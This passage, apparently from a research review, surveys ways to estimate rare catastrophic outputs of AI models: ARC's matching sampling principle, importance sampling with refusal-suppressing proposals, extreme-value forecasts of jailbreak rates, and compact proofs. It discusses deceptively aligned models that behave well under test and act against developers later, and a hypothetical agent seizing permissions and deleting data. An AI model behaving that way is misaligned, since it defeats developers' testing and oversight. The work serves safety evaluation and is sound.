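| Mean and variance | 0.00005 |
| Also the third | 0.0006 |
| Also the fourth | 0.0026 |
| True value | 0.0024 |

This is encouraging, but a fixed number of cumulants describes the tail less well further out. If we raise the threshold from 4 to 6, the estimate from four cumulants is about 70 times too low. The computation needed to track more cumulants grows quickly. A layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, although many are duplicates and Wu and colleagues found a more compact way to store them.

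Their guarantees cover wide networks with random weights, in which the low-order cumulants matter most. Training can produce a network in which an obscure high-order relationship matters more than all the covariances. ARC's explanation, which it now often calls "advice", is supposed to help by giving the estimator a string of symbols describing the network's structure. For example, the advice might list the third-order cumulants worth tracking.

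### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that, with suitable advice, an algorithm of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. In its formal statement, $M_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, including the detector, and its input has two parts, a context $c$ and a remainder $x$. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator $G$ such that, for every setting of the weights $\theta$, there is some advice $\pi$, of length at most proportional to that of $\theta$, with which $G$ meets three conditions for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

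- It takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
- Its mean squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$

- It is mechanistic.

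The right-hand side of the formula is the expected squared error from averaging the outputs of $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs. If $\varepsilon$ is 1/256, for example, $G$ has to be as accurate as 65,536 random runs, in about the time they would take.

The context prevents a trivial solution. If there were only one average to estimate, the advice could contain the answer and the estimator could copy it. Splitting the input creates a separate average for each context. If $c$ is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages, far too many to list in advice the size of the network, so the advice has to capture something general about how the network works. ARC asks for accuracy only on average over contexts because a context could encode a complicated program, and the advice could not explain all possible programs when it has to be the same for every context.

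Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak requirement when the event is rare. If $p$ is 10⁻⁹ and the budget is 65,536 runs, an estimator that always returns zero meets it easily, because its squared error is 10⁻¹⁸ and the formula allows about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A tester who saw no hits would also estimate zero.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks leave little room for improvement. If a network's average depends on 1,024 effectively random outputs and there is time to check only 512, even the best estimate is not much better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in such cases will do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit. The example of the three conditions shows how this could happen, but the principle does not guarantee it.

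Good advice is useful only if someone can find it. In the "train and explain" version of the principle, a second algorithm runs alongside training and writes the advice as the weights change. It may use only as much computing time as training does, up to a constant factor. The estimator must match sampling on average over the random choices made in training, as well as over contexts. If writing the advice took as long as training, the developer's computing bill would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

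*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why ARC wants to watch training instead of studying only the finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could end up like this, no analysis of them would be enough, but the training process would still contain the information that produced them.

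ARC lets the estimator rely on advice it may be unable to check. Suppose the training algorithm tries a vast number of random networks and keeps one whose average output is high by luck. The explaining algorithm can record this in the advice, but it has no short way to demonstrate it. Making the advice checkable would multiply the allowed running time by the number of weights, which is at least in the billions for a modern language model.

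Wu and colleagues call the conjecture bold. It would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and each program's strategies, without having them play.

### What "mechanistic" means

Without the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic, naive sampling would satisfy the principle with no advice. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement that someone could prove or refute.

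ARC's working rule is never to assume that a network's unseen behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits as input, a crude heuristic argument gives its average output as 0, and running it on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$ (about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ for 100-bit inputs), because the 100 runs are not evidence about the other inputs. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation of why to exist, and the estimator may return 1 only if it is given that explanation.

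This rule looks perverse, since anyone who saw 100 identical results would expect the next to be the same. It makes more sense for a deceptively aligned model, whose good behaviour in tests is no guide to how it will behave later. ARC also applies the rule to the parts of a network, so the estimator cannot assume that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated in 100 samples.

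The rule still allows an estimator to run the network. Suppose a network takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its average output is 0.49, although a simple argument predicts 0.5, and a tester needs about 10,000 samples to notice the difference. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the network happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. If the advice identifies those ten bits, the estimator can compute the exact average by trying all 1,024 combinations. It may also choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it does not treat them as representative of the others.

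ARC makes an exception for the data. Researchers have to measure how often people ask for homework help, because they can't deduce it from a network's weights. ARC is comfortable with this because training may have shaped a model to look good to its developers, but the data hasn't been shaped to deceive them unless someone has tampered with it.

### When an explanation is complete

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has a test of whether an explanation has left anything out, which it calls surprise accounting. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of very small trained networks, gives a worked example. The test measures surprise in bits, so an outcome with a one-in-two chance carries one bit and an outcome with a one-in-2,048 chance carries 11, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. Researchers add the surprise in the facts about the network that the explanation relies on to any surprise that remains in the network's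 performance given the explanation. They compare the total with the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network, which would be 10 for picking the best of 1,024 random networks. The explanation is complete if the total is no higher than that number.

The smallest network in the example has ten weights. It receives two numbers and has to pick out the smaller, and it errs about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers checked whether each weight was positive or negative and whether four of them were larger than 1 in size, which took 14 bits. From this they deduced that the network follows a simple linear rule in each of several regions of the input space. In four regions they compared two coefficients, which took 4 bits in all. In two others they found the coefficients equal to within one part in 2,048, which took 11 bits each and brought the total to 40. These facts predict the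 error rate almost exactly, so no surprise remains. ARC thinks training plausibly used about 40 bits to find such a network, so it regards the explanation as complete.

This test is stricter than a replacement score. A table of everything the network does would earn a perfect replacement score, but it would contain an enormous amount of surprise. ARC would reject even its own region-by-region method for a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC now concentrates on comparing its methods' accuracy with that of sampling, which it considers easier than complete explanation and more relevant to rare events.

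### How accurate the estimate has to be

A basic objection to this approach is that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least as hard as some problems that computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can solve. ARC accepts this but argues that it needs only estimates good enough to reveal a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe.

Its example is a model that behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold, so a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If there are 100 clauses and we treat them as independent, the probability of satisfying them all is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Finding out whether any input satisfies a particular formula may be infeasible, but this figure is exactly the average over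 random formulas, so it is a reasonable estimate for a formula picked at random. It could be far too low if training favoured a formula that is easy to satisfy. In that case, the training process contains evidence of the bias, and the estimator needs only as much information as the process that chose the formula.

Because ARC expects a deceptive model's $p$ to be far above a benign one's, the estimate can be rough. If the true values were 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻²⁰, estimates wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction would still distinguish the two models. The estimator would only have to detect that the deceptive model would deliberately cause a catastrophe under some conditions, without working out how often a benign model would cause one by accident.

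This makes random errors fairly harmless, but an error due to missing structure may be much larger than a factor of 1,000, as the Sudoku calculations show. It may also be largest for the models that matter most. If the advice omits the mechanism by which a deceptive model decides that it is not being tested, the estimator could give that model about the same $p$ as a benign one. ARC's answer is that whatever the model learns in training should also go into the advice, including anything it would need to plan against its developers. ARC does not yet know how to do this, and concedes that it has not fully understood even one non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into advice.

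## The case for measuring rare outputs by directed sampling

Many researchers measure rare failures without trying to explain the network. They change the model or its inputs until the bad output is common, count how often it occurs, and correct the count for the change. When this works, a tester can estimate the rate of a one-in-a-million failure from a few hundred samples, without the advice that ARC's estimators need and no one yet knows how to write. The tester also gets examples of the failure, which an estimate from the weights does not provide.

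### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Language models usually choose each token at random, according to probabilities they have calculated, so one prompt can get many different responses. Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular prompt produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability:

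$$e(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,C(y).$$

The overall probability $p$ is the average of $e(x)$ over prompts drawn from $D$.

A developer can also set a model to always pick its most likely next token. Each prompt then either always or never triggers the failure, so $e(x)$ is 1 or 0, and $p$ is the share of prompts that trigger it. Wu and Hilton estimated a probability of this kind, so they used importance sampling to search for unusual inputs. Most later studies hold the prompt fixed and search for unusual outputs.

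Two models can have the same $p$ and fail in different ways. Suppose $p$ is one in a million for both, but the first model fails every time on one prompt in a million, while the second fails on every prompt once in a million responses. A tester who samples one response to each of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly see no failures from either. A user who discovers a bad prompt for the first model can share it, and it will cause the failure for everyone, whereas a user of the second model has to keep retrying. Sampling many responses to one prompt would eventually expose the second model's failures but almost never the first's.

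*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five safety-trained models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The number of samples also affected which model looked safer, because Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but more after about 1,000.

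### Correcting the count

For a fixed prompt, we can drop $x$ from the notation and write $e$ for the probability we want. Let $Q$ be a proposal distribution, such as a modified version of the model that misbehaves often. If we multiply and divide each term of the sum by $Q(y)$, we get

$$e = \sum_y P(y)\,C(y) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,C(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\big[w(y)\,C(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

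This is the importance sampling identity. A tester draws $N$ responses from $Q$, adds up the weights $w(y)$ of the harmful ones, and divides by $N$. Each draw contributes $e$ on average, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it also equals $e$ on average, as long as $Q$ gives some probability to every harmful response the model could produce. The tester can calculate the weights exactly, because a language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens.

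Suppose a model answers a dangerous request directly once in a million responses and refuses the rest of the time. A tester finds a proposal distribution in which half the responses are direct answers, with the probability of every direct answer raised by the same factor. Each direct answer then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. About 500 of 1,000 samples will be direct answers, so the estimate is about 10⁻⁶, typically within 3%. Naive sampling would need about a billion samples to be as accurate.

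Now suppose the tester wrongly guesses that the model's weak point is fiction. The resulting proposal produces a harmless story half the time and a direct answer only once in 100 million responses. There is a 99.999% chance that 1,000 samples contain no direct answer, which makes the estimate exactly zero. The method is still unbiased. About one in 100,000 such experiments would contain a direct answer, with a weight of 100, and give an estimate of 0.1. These rare overestimates bring the average up to the true value of 10⁻⁶.

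This zero is less informative than a zero from naive sampling. By the rule of three, if 1,000 ordinary runs produce no hits, $e$ is below 0.003 with 95% confidence. For 1,000 runs of the proposal, the same rule gives an upper bound only on the proposal's failure rate. To turn that into a bound on the model's failure rate, the tester would need to know the importance weights of responses that never appeared.

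The estimate can still be far too low when the tester finds hits. Suppose the model also has a second way to fail, in which it gives the dangerous information inside a story once in a billion responses. A proposal that produces this story half the time will yield about 500 hits with identical weights. The tester will report a probability of 10⁻⁹ with an apparent error of 3%, although the true value is about 1,000 times higher because the proposal misses the first, more common failure.

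*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives a formula that separates the two things that can go wrong. If $\hat e$ is the estimate and $r$ is the chance that a sample from the proposal is a hit,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat e)}{e^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

The first term is large when hits are scarce. In the second, $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies the different ways of failing, and is zero if it amplifies them all by the same factor. In the example with two ways to fail, $\chi^2$ is about 50 million, even though $r$ is a half, which looks excellent. The standard deviation of the estimate from 1,000 runs is therefore about 300 times the true probability, ten times larger than for naive sampling with the same number of runs. The tester cannot tell this from the sample, because the observed weights are all equal and the responses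 that would reveal the problem are missing.

The best possible proposal would produce only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the model does. Every weight would then equal $e$, so a single sample would give the exact answer. But constructing this proposal requires knowing $e$, so researchers have to approximate the proposal. Long responses make this harder, because the weight is a product over tokens. If the proposal's and the model's probabilities differ by a factor of 1.05 in the same direction at each of 1,000 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 10²¹. A useful proposal has to stay very close to the model at almost every token and still make harmful responses common.

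### Building a proposal

The New York and Columbia researchers build their proposal without training, by adjusting the model's activations while it runs so that it refuses less often. To keep the importance weights from becoming extreme, they let the altered model write only the opening tokens of a response and have the original write the rest. Tokens written by the original have a ratio of 1, so they leave the weight unchanged. The researchers also blend some of the original's token probabilities into the altered model's.

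They choose the strength of the adjustment, the handover point and the amount of blending by trying random combinations on a tenth of the requests. They keep the combination that gives the highest probability to the harmful responses they found, with those responses weighted to reflect how likely the original model was to produce them. They use the same proposal for all the requests.

This method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The researchers report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, whereas 500 ordinary samples would miss such an event 95% of the time. They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or make up facts in response to innocuous but leading questions. On these questions, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped most with flattery,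 which was rarer than making up facts.

The checks stop at about 10⁻⁴, however, because the reference values come from 10,000 samples and the researchers left out requests with no harmful response in those samples. Even at 10⁻³ the reference values are imprecise, since ten hits in 10,000 samples are compatible with any probability from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some reported estimates are far smaller, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to the model Phi-4, and the experiments don't test whether these are right.

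To check estimates much further into the tail, the Columbia group that developed iterative unalignment chose events whose probability it could calculate another way. The main event was a particular token appearing somewhere in a 10-, 30- or 50-token continuation of a fixed prompt. On each ordinary run, the researchers added up the probabilities the model gave that token at each step, stopping if it appeared. On average over many runs, this sum equals the probability of the event, and every run contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears. For the rarest events, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, this method gave reference values with a standard error of about 1%.

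The researchers train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and use this copy as the proposal. They train it on a "surrogate", a smooth score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. When the event is a particular token, the surrogate is the average log probability that the copy gives that token. They also penalise the copy for its KL divergence from the original, and strengthen the penalty when the observed importance weights become too uneven. Unlike the steering method, this method needs no examples of the event.

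The group compared methods by the number of samples needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million weights, iterative unalignment needed about 1,100 samples and naive sampling about 92 million. When training the proposal is included, iterative unalignment was about 950 times more efficient than naive sampling. The gain was generally smaller but still substantial on Gemma-2, which is about 20 times larger. With 128 samples after training, 95% of the estimates for the rarest GPT-2 events were typically within a factor of 15 of the truth.

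Training a proposal is worthwhile only for rare events. The group also tried events in which three particular words had to appear in order, though not next to each other, within ten tokens.

| Probability of the event | Naive samples needed | Samples needed after training | Saving in computation, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02× (a loss) |
| 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4× (a loss) |
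| 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4× |
| 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6× |
| 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35× |

When the three words could appear in any order, the greatest saving in samples fell from a factor of about 2,090 to 196, because the proposal had to cover every ordering. Real failures present the same difficulty on a larger scale, since they can happen in many ways.

The group also found that mean squared error, a standard measure of accuracy, can hide the worst errors. When error is measured relative to the true probability, an estimate of zero scores only 1, while an estimate ten times too high scores 81. For one event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, the method's estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this measure the method improved more on naive sampling for that event than for any other. The group therefore counts errors in powers of ten, which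 makes an estimate of zero infinitely wrong. This suits safety testing, where an underestimate is usually more dangerous than an overestimate.

### Sampling without a trained proposal

Dorman and Gillman, with colleagues at the University of Nottingham, adapted a method that physicists use to simulate rare events in molecules. They start from a score $\phi(y)$ for each response and sample from the distribution

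$$P_\lambda(y) \propto e^{-\lambda \phi(y)}\,P(y),$$

in which the number $\lambda$ controls how strongly they favour extreme scores. They take a completed text, cut it at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and keep or reject the new version according to a rule that depends on its score. Repeating this many times produces samples from $P_\lambda$. They increase the bias gradually, then combine the samples from all its values to reconstruct the original distribution.

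The researchers tried this on TinyStories-8M, a model with a few million weights trained on simple children's stories, using the opening of a story about a rhinoceros. One of their scores was the reading age needed to understand the text. Using roughly as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary completions, the method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than those completions did. Some estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the runs, so they are probably accurate only to the nearest power of ten. There are no independent values to check them against.

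This sampling also showed what the rare outputs looked like. The highest reading ages were far above any in the training data, and many of these texts consisted largely of repeated syllables, such as a character's name extended to "Trurururururu". The model still gave them fairly high probability. Dorman and Gillman suggest that a lightweight filter on repeated tokens could block such outputs, a remedy one would not think of from the probability alone.

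Their method works best with a score that changes smoothly. A detector that returns only 0 or 1 doesn't show when a text has come closer to failing, so they recommend building a smooth proxy for failures detected this way. The Columbia group ran the method on its token events with 38% more computation than its own method used, and recorded no hits for events rarer than about 10⁻⁵.

In a forum post, Pernice and Aranguri, of MIT and Goodfire, describe a way to avoid weights. They use two versions of Qwen 3 4B, the original and one with its tendency to refuse removed, and blend the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token. A setting $\alpha$ controls the blend, from 0 for the altered version to 1 for the original. They found that once the model complies with a harmful request less than half the time, the logarithm of its compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line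 as $\alpha$ rises. They therefore measure the rate at settings where compliance is common and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$. For example, if the model complied 10% of the time at 0.5 and 1% of the time at 0.6, the line would predict a rate of 10⁻⁶ for the original.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on prompts from a set of 200 harmful requests, keeping those on which the original model had not complied in 100 attempts. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than naive sampling to separate the prompts on which the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts from those on which it never did. This test measures only how well the method sorts prompts, so the result would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The saving is therefore not directly comparable with those in the other studies, which are for estimating the probability accurately.

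Pernice and Aranguri also report beating importance sampling, but their version drew responses directly from the altered model, without the tuning that the steering method uses to keep the weights even. They observed the straight line in only one pair of models and say it may not hold elsewhere. If it bends between the last measured setting and the original model, the tester will get no warning.

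### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer can't learn much about deployment from an accurate estimate for one prompt, because small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful response. In the steering study, another model wrote 25 paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to get round the safeguards. The estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.19 for one request to Phi-4, and from exactly zero to 0.14 for one to Qwen2.5-7B. The high estimates seem to be real, since with 100 ordinary samples for each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst paraphrases.

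Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, set out to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from a small test. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Let $e_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, so that it is a reasonable guess for the worst of $n$ prompts. They convert each test prompt's elicitation probability into the score $-\ln(-\ln e(x))$ and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The assumption is equivalent to

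$$-\ln e_n = c\,n^{-k},$$

where the fit determines the constants $c$ and $k$.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten, so the worst prompt should have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵ among 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, among 100,000. These predictions can be made even if none of the 1,000 tests produced a bad response.

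Many mildly dangerous prompts can also add up. If each of $n$ prompts receives one response, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - e(x_i)\big).$$

With 100,000 prompts at 10⁻⁶ each, this is about 10%, although no single prompt is likely to fail.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and gave them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Then they used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts, was too low 72% of the time. When forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000, Jones and colleagues'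 method was within a factor of ten for 86% of the misuse cases.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. So the method is usually accurate but occasionally far off, as one would expect from a line fitted to ten points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

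Most of these experiments used the model's token probabilities to calculate the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it. Measuring how often the model gave useful instructions would have taken too many samples. The calculated probability is only a proxy, because a model could give the same information in many other words. The steering method can supply better inputs for the forecast. Its developers used estimates for 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions matched well.

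These forecasts also assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Pernice and Aranguri add that the pattern may depend more on how the prompts in a dataset vary than on how a model's responses to one prompt vary. That would not matter to a developer with a representative set of prompts, but it is a reason not to expect the same curve from a different set.

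### What the search needs to start from

All of these methods need some signal that points toward the failure. The steering method needs sets of harmful and harmless requests to find the adjustment that reduces refusals. For flattery and invented facts, it needs example responses that show the trait. It also needs some sampled failures to tune the proposal. Iterative unalignment needs a surrogate, the Nottingham group needs a smooth score, and Pernice and Aranguri need a second model that fails often. Jones and colleagues need some test prompts that come noticeably closer to failing than others.

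This requirement is modest for misuse. Developers know roughly what a dangerous answer looks like, and safety training seems to make such answers rare without removing the model's ability to give them, so reducing its tendency to refuse is a sensible way to search for them. A tester may still miss some kinds of failure, but the ones that appear are likely to be those the safeguards were preventing.

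The search signal does not have to describe the failure exactly. The Columbia group discusses an autonomous agent that gains permissions it should not have and then deletes important data. A smooth score for the whole sequence would be hard to write, but the agent cannot delete anything without issuing a delete command, so a tester could score that command instead. The proposal would waste samples on delete commands that fail for lack of permission, but the detector would count those as harmless. A signal that is too broad only wastes computation, whereas one that leaves out some ways of failing can make the estimate much too low. In preliminary experiments, the group found that broader signals still worked, with errors that grew as the signal matched the event less closely. Its main experiments used informative signals for events that the group had defined itself.

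It is much less clear what signal would find a failure that no one has thought of. Hilton's model that waits for the year 2032 may answer every ordinary prompt harmlessly, even after a tester has removed its tendency to refuse, because its good behaviour does not depend on refusing. Sampling more responses would not help if none of the prompts suggests the right date, and the ten highest scores in a small test would show no sign of the plan. Unless the tester thinks of the date, the estimate will be at or near zero, as it would be for a model with no such plan.

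## The case for proofs about a network's behaviour

A proof covers every input of a stated kind, including those no one has thought to try, so its advocates see it as the only way to set a firm limit on behaviour that no one has observed. Passing every test limits the failure rate only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, and a heuristic argument may wrongly assume independence. *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from the Topos Institute, calls formal proofs the "highest standard of trustworthiness" for an explanation.

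Researchers have been proving things about neural networks for years, but mostly about inputs close to a single given input. For example, they prove that no slight change to a particular photograph will alter the label the network gives it. A limit on $p$ requires a statement about all the inputs in $D$.

### Replacing brute force with an explanation

The simplest way to prove something about every input is to run the network on every input. This gives the exact answer, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts just ten tokens long. At the other extreme, we can prove that a network's accuracy is at least 0% without running it, but this is true of any network.

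Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for something in between. They prove statements of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x, M(x))] \ge b,$$

where $f$ scores the network's output, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights, the program never returns more than the true average. The length of the proof is essentially the time the program takes to run. Gross and colleagues want the proof to be compact, meaning that the program runs quickly, and tight, meaning that $b$ is close to the truth.

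A mechanistic explanation helps by showing which inputs the network treats alike, so that one calculation can cover all of them. Causal scrubbing replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with activations from randomly chosen inputs, but a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts do as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. It makes a proved bound a much stricter test of an explanation than a replacement score.

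### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and on average the networks answer 99.92% of them correctly.

A transformer's attention mechanism gives each input item a weight and passes on a weighted mixture. In these networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the mixture, and the network copies it to the output.

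Suppose the input is 5, 9, 40, 12. The network produces its answer at the last position, so the 12 has a special role. Gross and colleagues proved that, roughly speaking, a mixture of smaller numbers cannot push this kind of network further towards a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. To certify the input, they therefore only have to check sequences in which the largest number is 40, the last is 12, and at most one other value, 5 or 9, appears. These checks also help to certify many other inputs. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long the list is, so this is called the cubic proof.

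To save more time, the researchers assume the worst-case order of the numbers, and they count a sequence as an error whenever the check fails, even if the network gets it right. The sub-cubic proof is shorter still and also groups together all the numbers that are well below the largest. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies.

| Proof | Accuracy proved (average) | Resulting cap on failures | Arithmetic operations |
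|---|---|---|---|
| No computation | 0% | 100% | none |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2 million |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 4.7% | 34 million |
| Brute force | 99.92% | 0.08% | 140 trillion |

Brute force takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, but the proof's upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 60 times the true rate. The proof saves far more computation on longer lists. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an average accuracy of 88.4%, while the true figure is about 99.5%.

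Gross and colleagues also found that a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound for the same amount of computation. Their sub-cubic proofs that assume attention depends only on a number's size tended to give tighter bounds for networks that followed this rule more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations found by any other method.

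### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, and the product is almost entirely one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more weight. This pattern is about 600 times stronger than the next one. Subtracting it from each matrix left small entries that looked random. These entries hardly affect the network's answers because they mostly cancel.

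A proof cannot simply assume this cancellation. When the researchers bounded the leftovers in each matrix separately and assumed the worst possible combination, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound on accuracy useless. They proved an accuracy of about 32% by bounding the leftovers in a cleverer way.

Suppose a network adds up 10,000 contributions, each either +0.01 or −0.01, and gives the wrong answer if the total exceeds 10. In the worst case the total is 100, so a proof that uses only the sizes of the contributions cannot rule out an error. But if the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is typically about 1 in size, and the chance that it exceeds 10 is about 10⁻²³.

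In this one-layer network, the researchers could avoid the problem by multiplying out the matrices, which takes a manageable amount of computation. Larger networks apply nonlinear functions between the multiplications, and a proof has to consider the many ways these functions might interact. In Daniel Filan's interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), Jason Gross, who led the work, said that one remedy may be to train networks further until the useless noise disappears. Another may be to arrange a network's internal directions systematically, so that a short calculation can put an upper bound on how much they overlap. He had not met any fundamental obstacle to proofs for larger networks, but he was describing ongoing projects, not results.

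### How large a network the proofs cover

Gross and his collaborators then studied small networks that perform modular addition (addition on a clock face) and related operations from group theory. Unlike the networks that find the largest number, these have a layer of neurons with a nonlinear function. In the modular addition network, each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles used to approximate the area under a curve, so the proof has to bound the error of the approximation. For the group operations, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Gross told Filan that the laborious part of the proofs, bounding the difference between an idealised network and the real one, was the same for all of these tasks. That part might therefore be reusable, but researchers still had to write the rest by hand for each network and task.

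*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that one set of features has to reconstruct the activations at many layers at once. In principle, a single general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. The proof would start with the crosscoder's own prediction of the loss, then limit how far the network can depart from it. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the limit on the discrepancy at layer $l$, then

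$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l.$$

Here $K_l$ is the largest factor by which layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input, and $\delta_l$ is an upper bound on the new error that arises at that layer. If every layer can double a difference and can add up to 0.01 of new error, the bound on the total error after ten layers is about 10, roughly 1,000 times the bound on the error added by any one layer.

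The researchers applied this to TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights that writes children's stories. They obtained useful bounds only for individual layers of neurons, not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from the simplifying assumption that each neuron responds only to its strongest feature. On average, that feature made up just 30% of the total size of the features' contributions to a neuron. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised the share to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%.

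The complete networks with useful bounds in this line of work are therefore one-layer networks that do arithmetic or compare numbers. A model with 33 million weights is already too large for useful bounds, though it is tiny by commercial standards.

### From 99% to one in a billion

Even a successful proof of this kind puts only a loose limit on the probability of very rare events. If a network is proved right at least 99% of the time and every catastrophe counts as a wrong answer, then $p$ is at most 1%. A tester who saw no catastrophes in 300 runs would get about the same limit, although only with 95% confidence.

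To get a lower limit, suppose a proof divides the inputs into cases, where case $i$ has probability $q_i$ and the proof shows that the network fails on at most a fraction $u_i$ of it. Then

$$p \le \sum_i q_i\,u_i.$$

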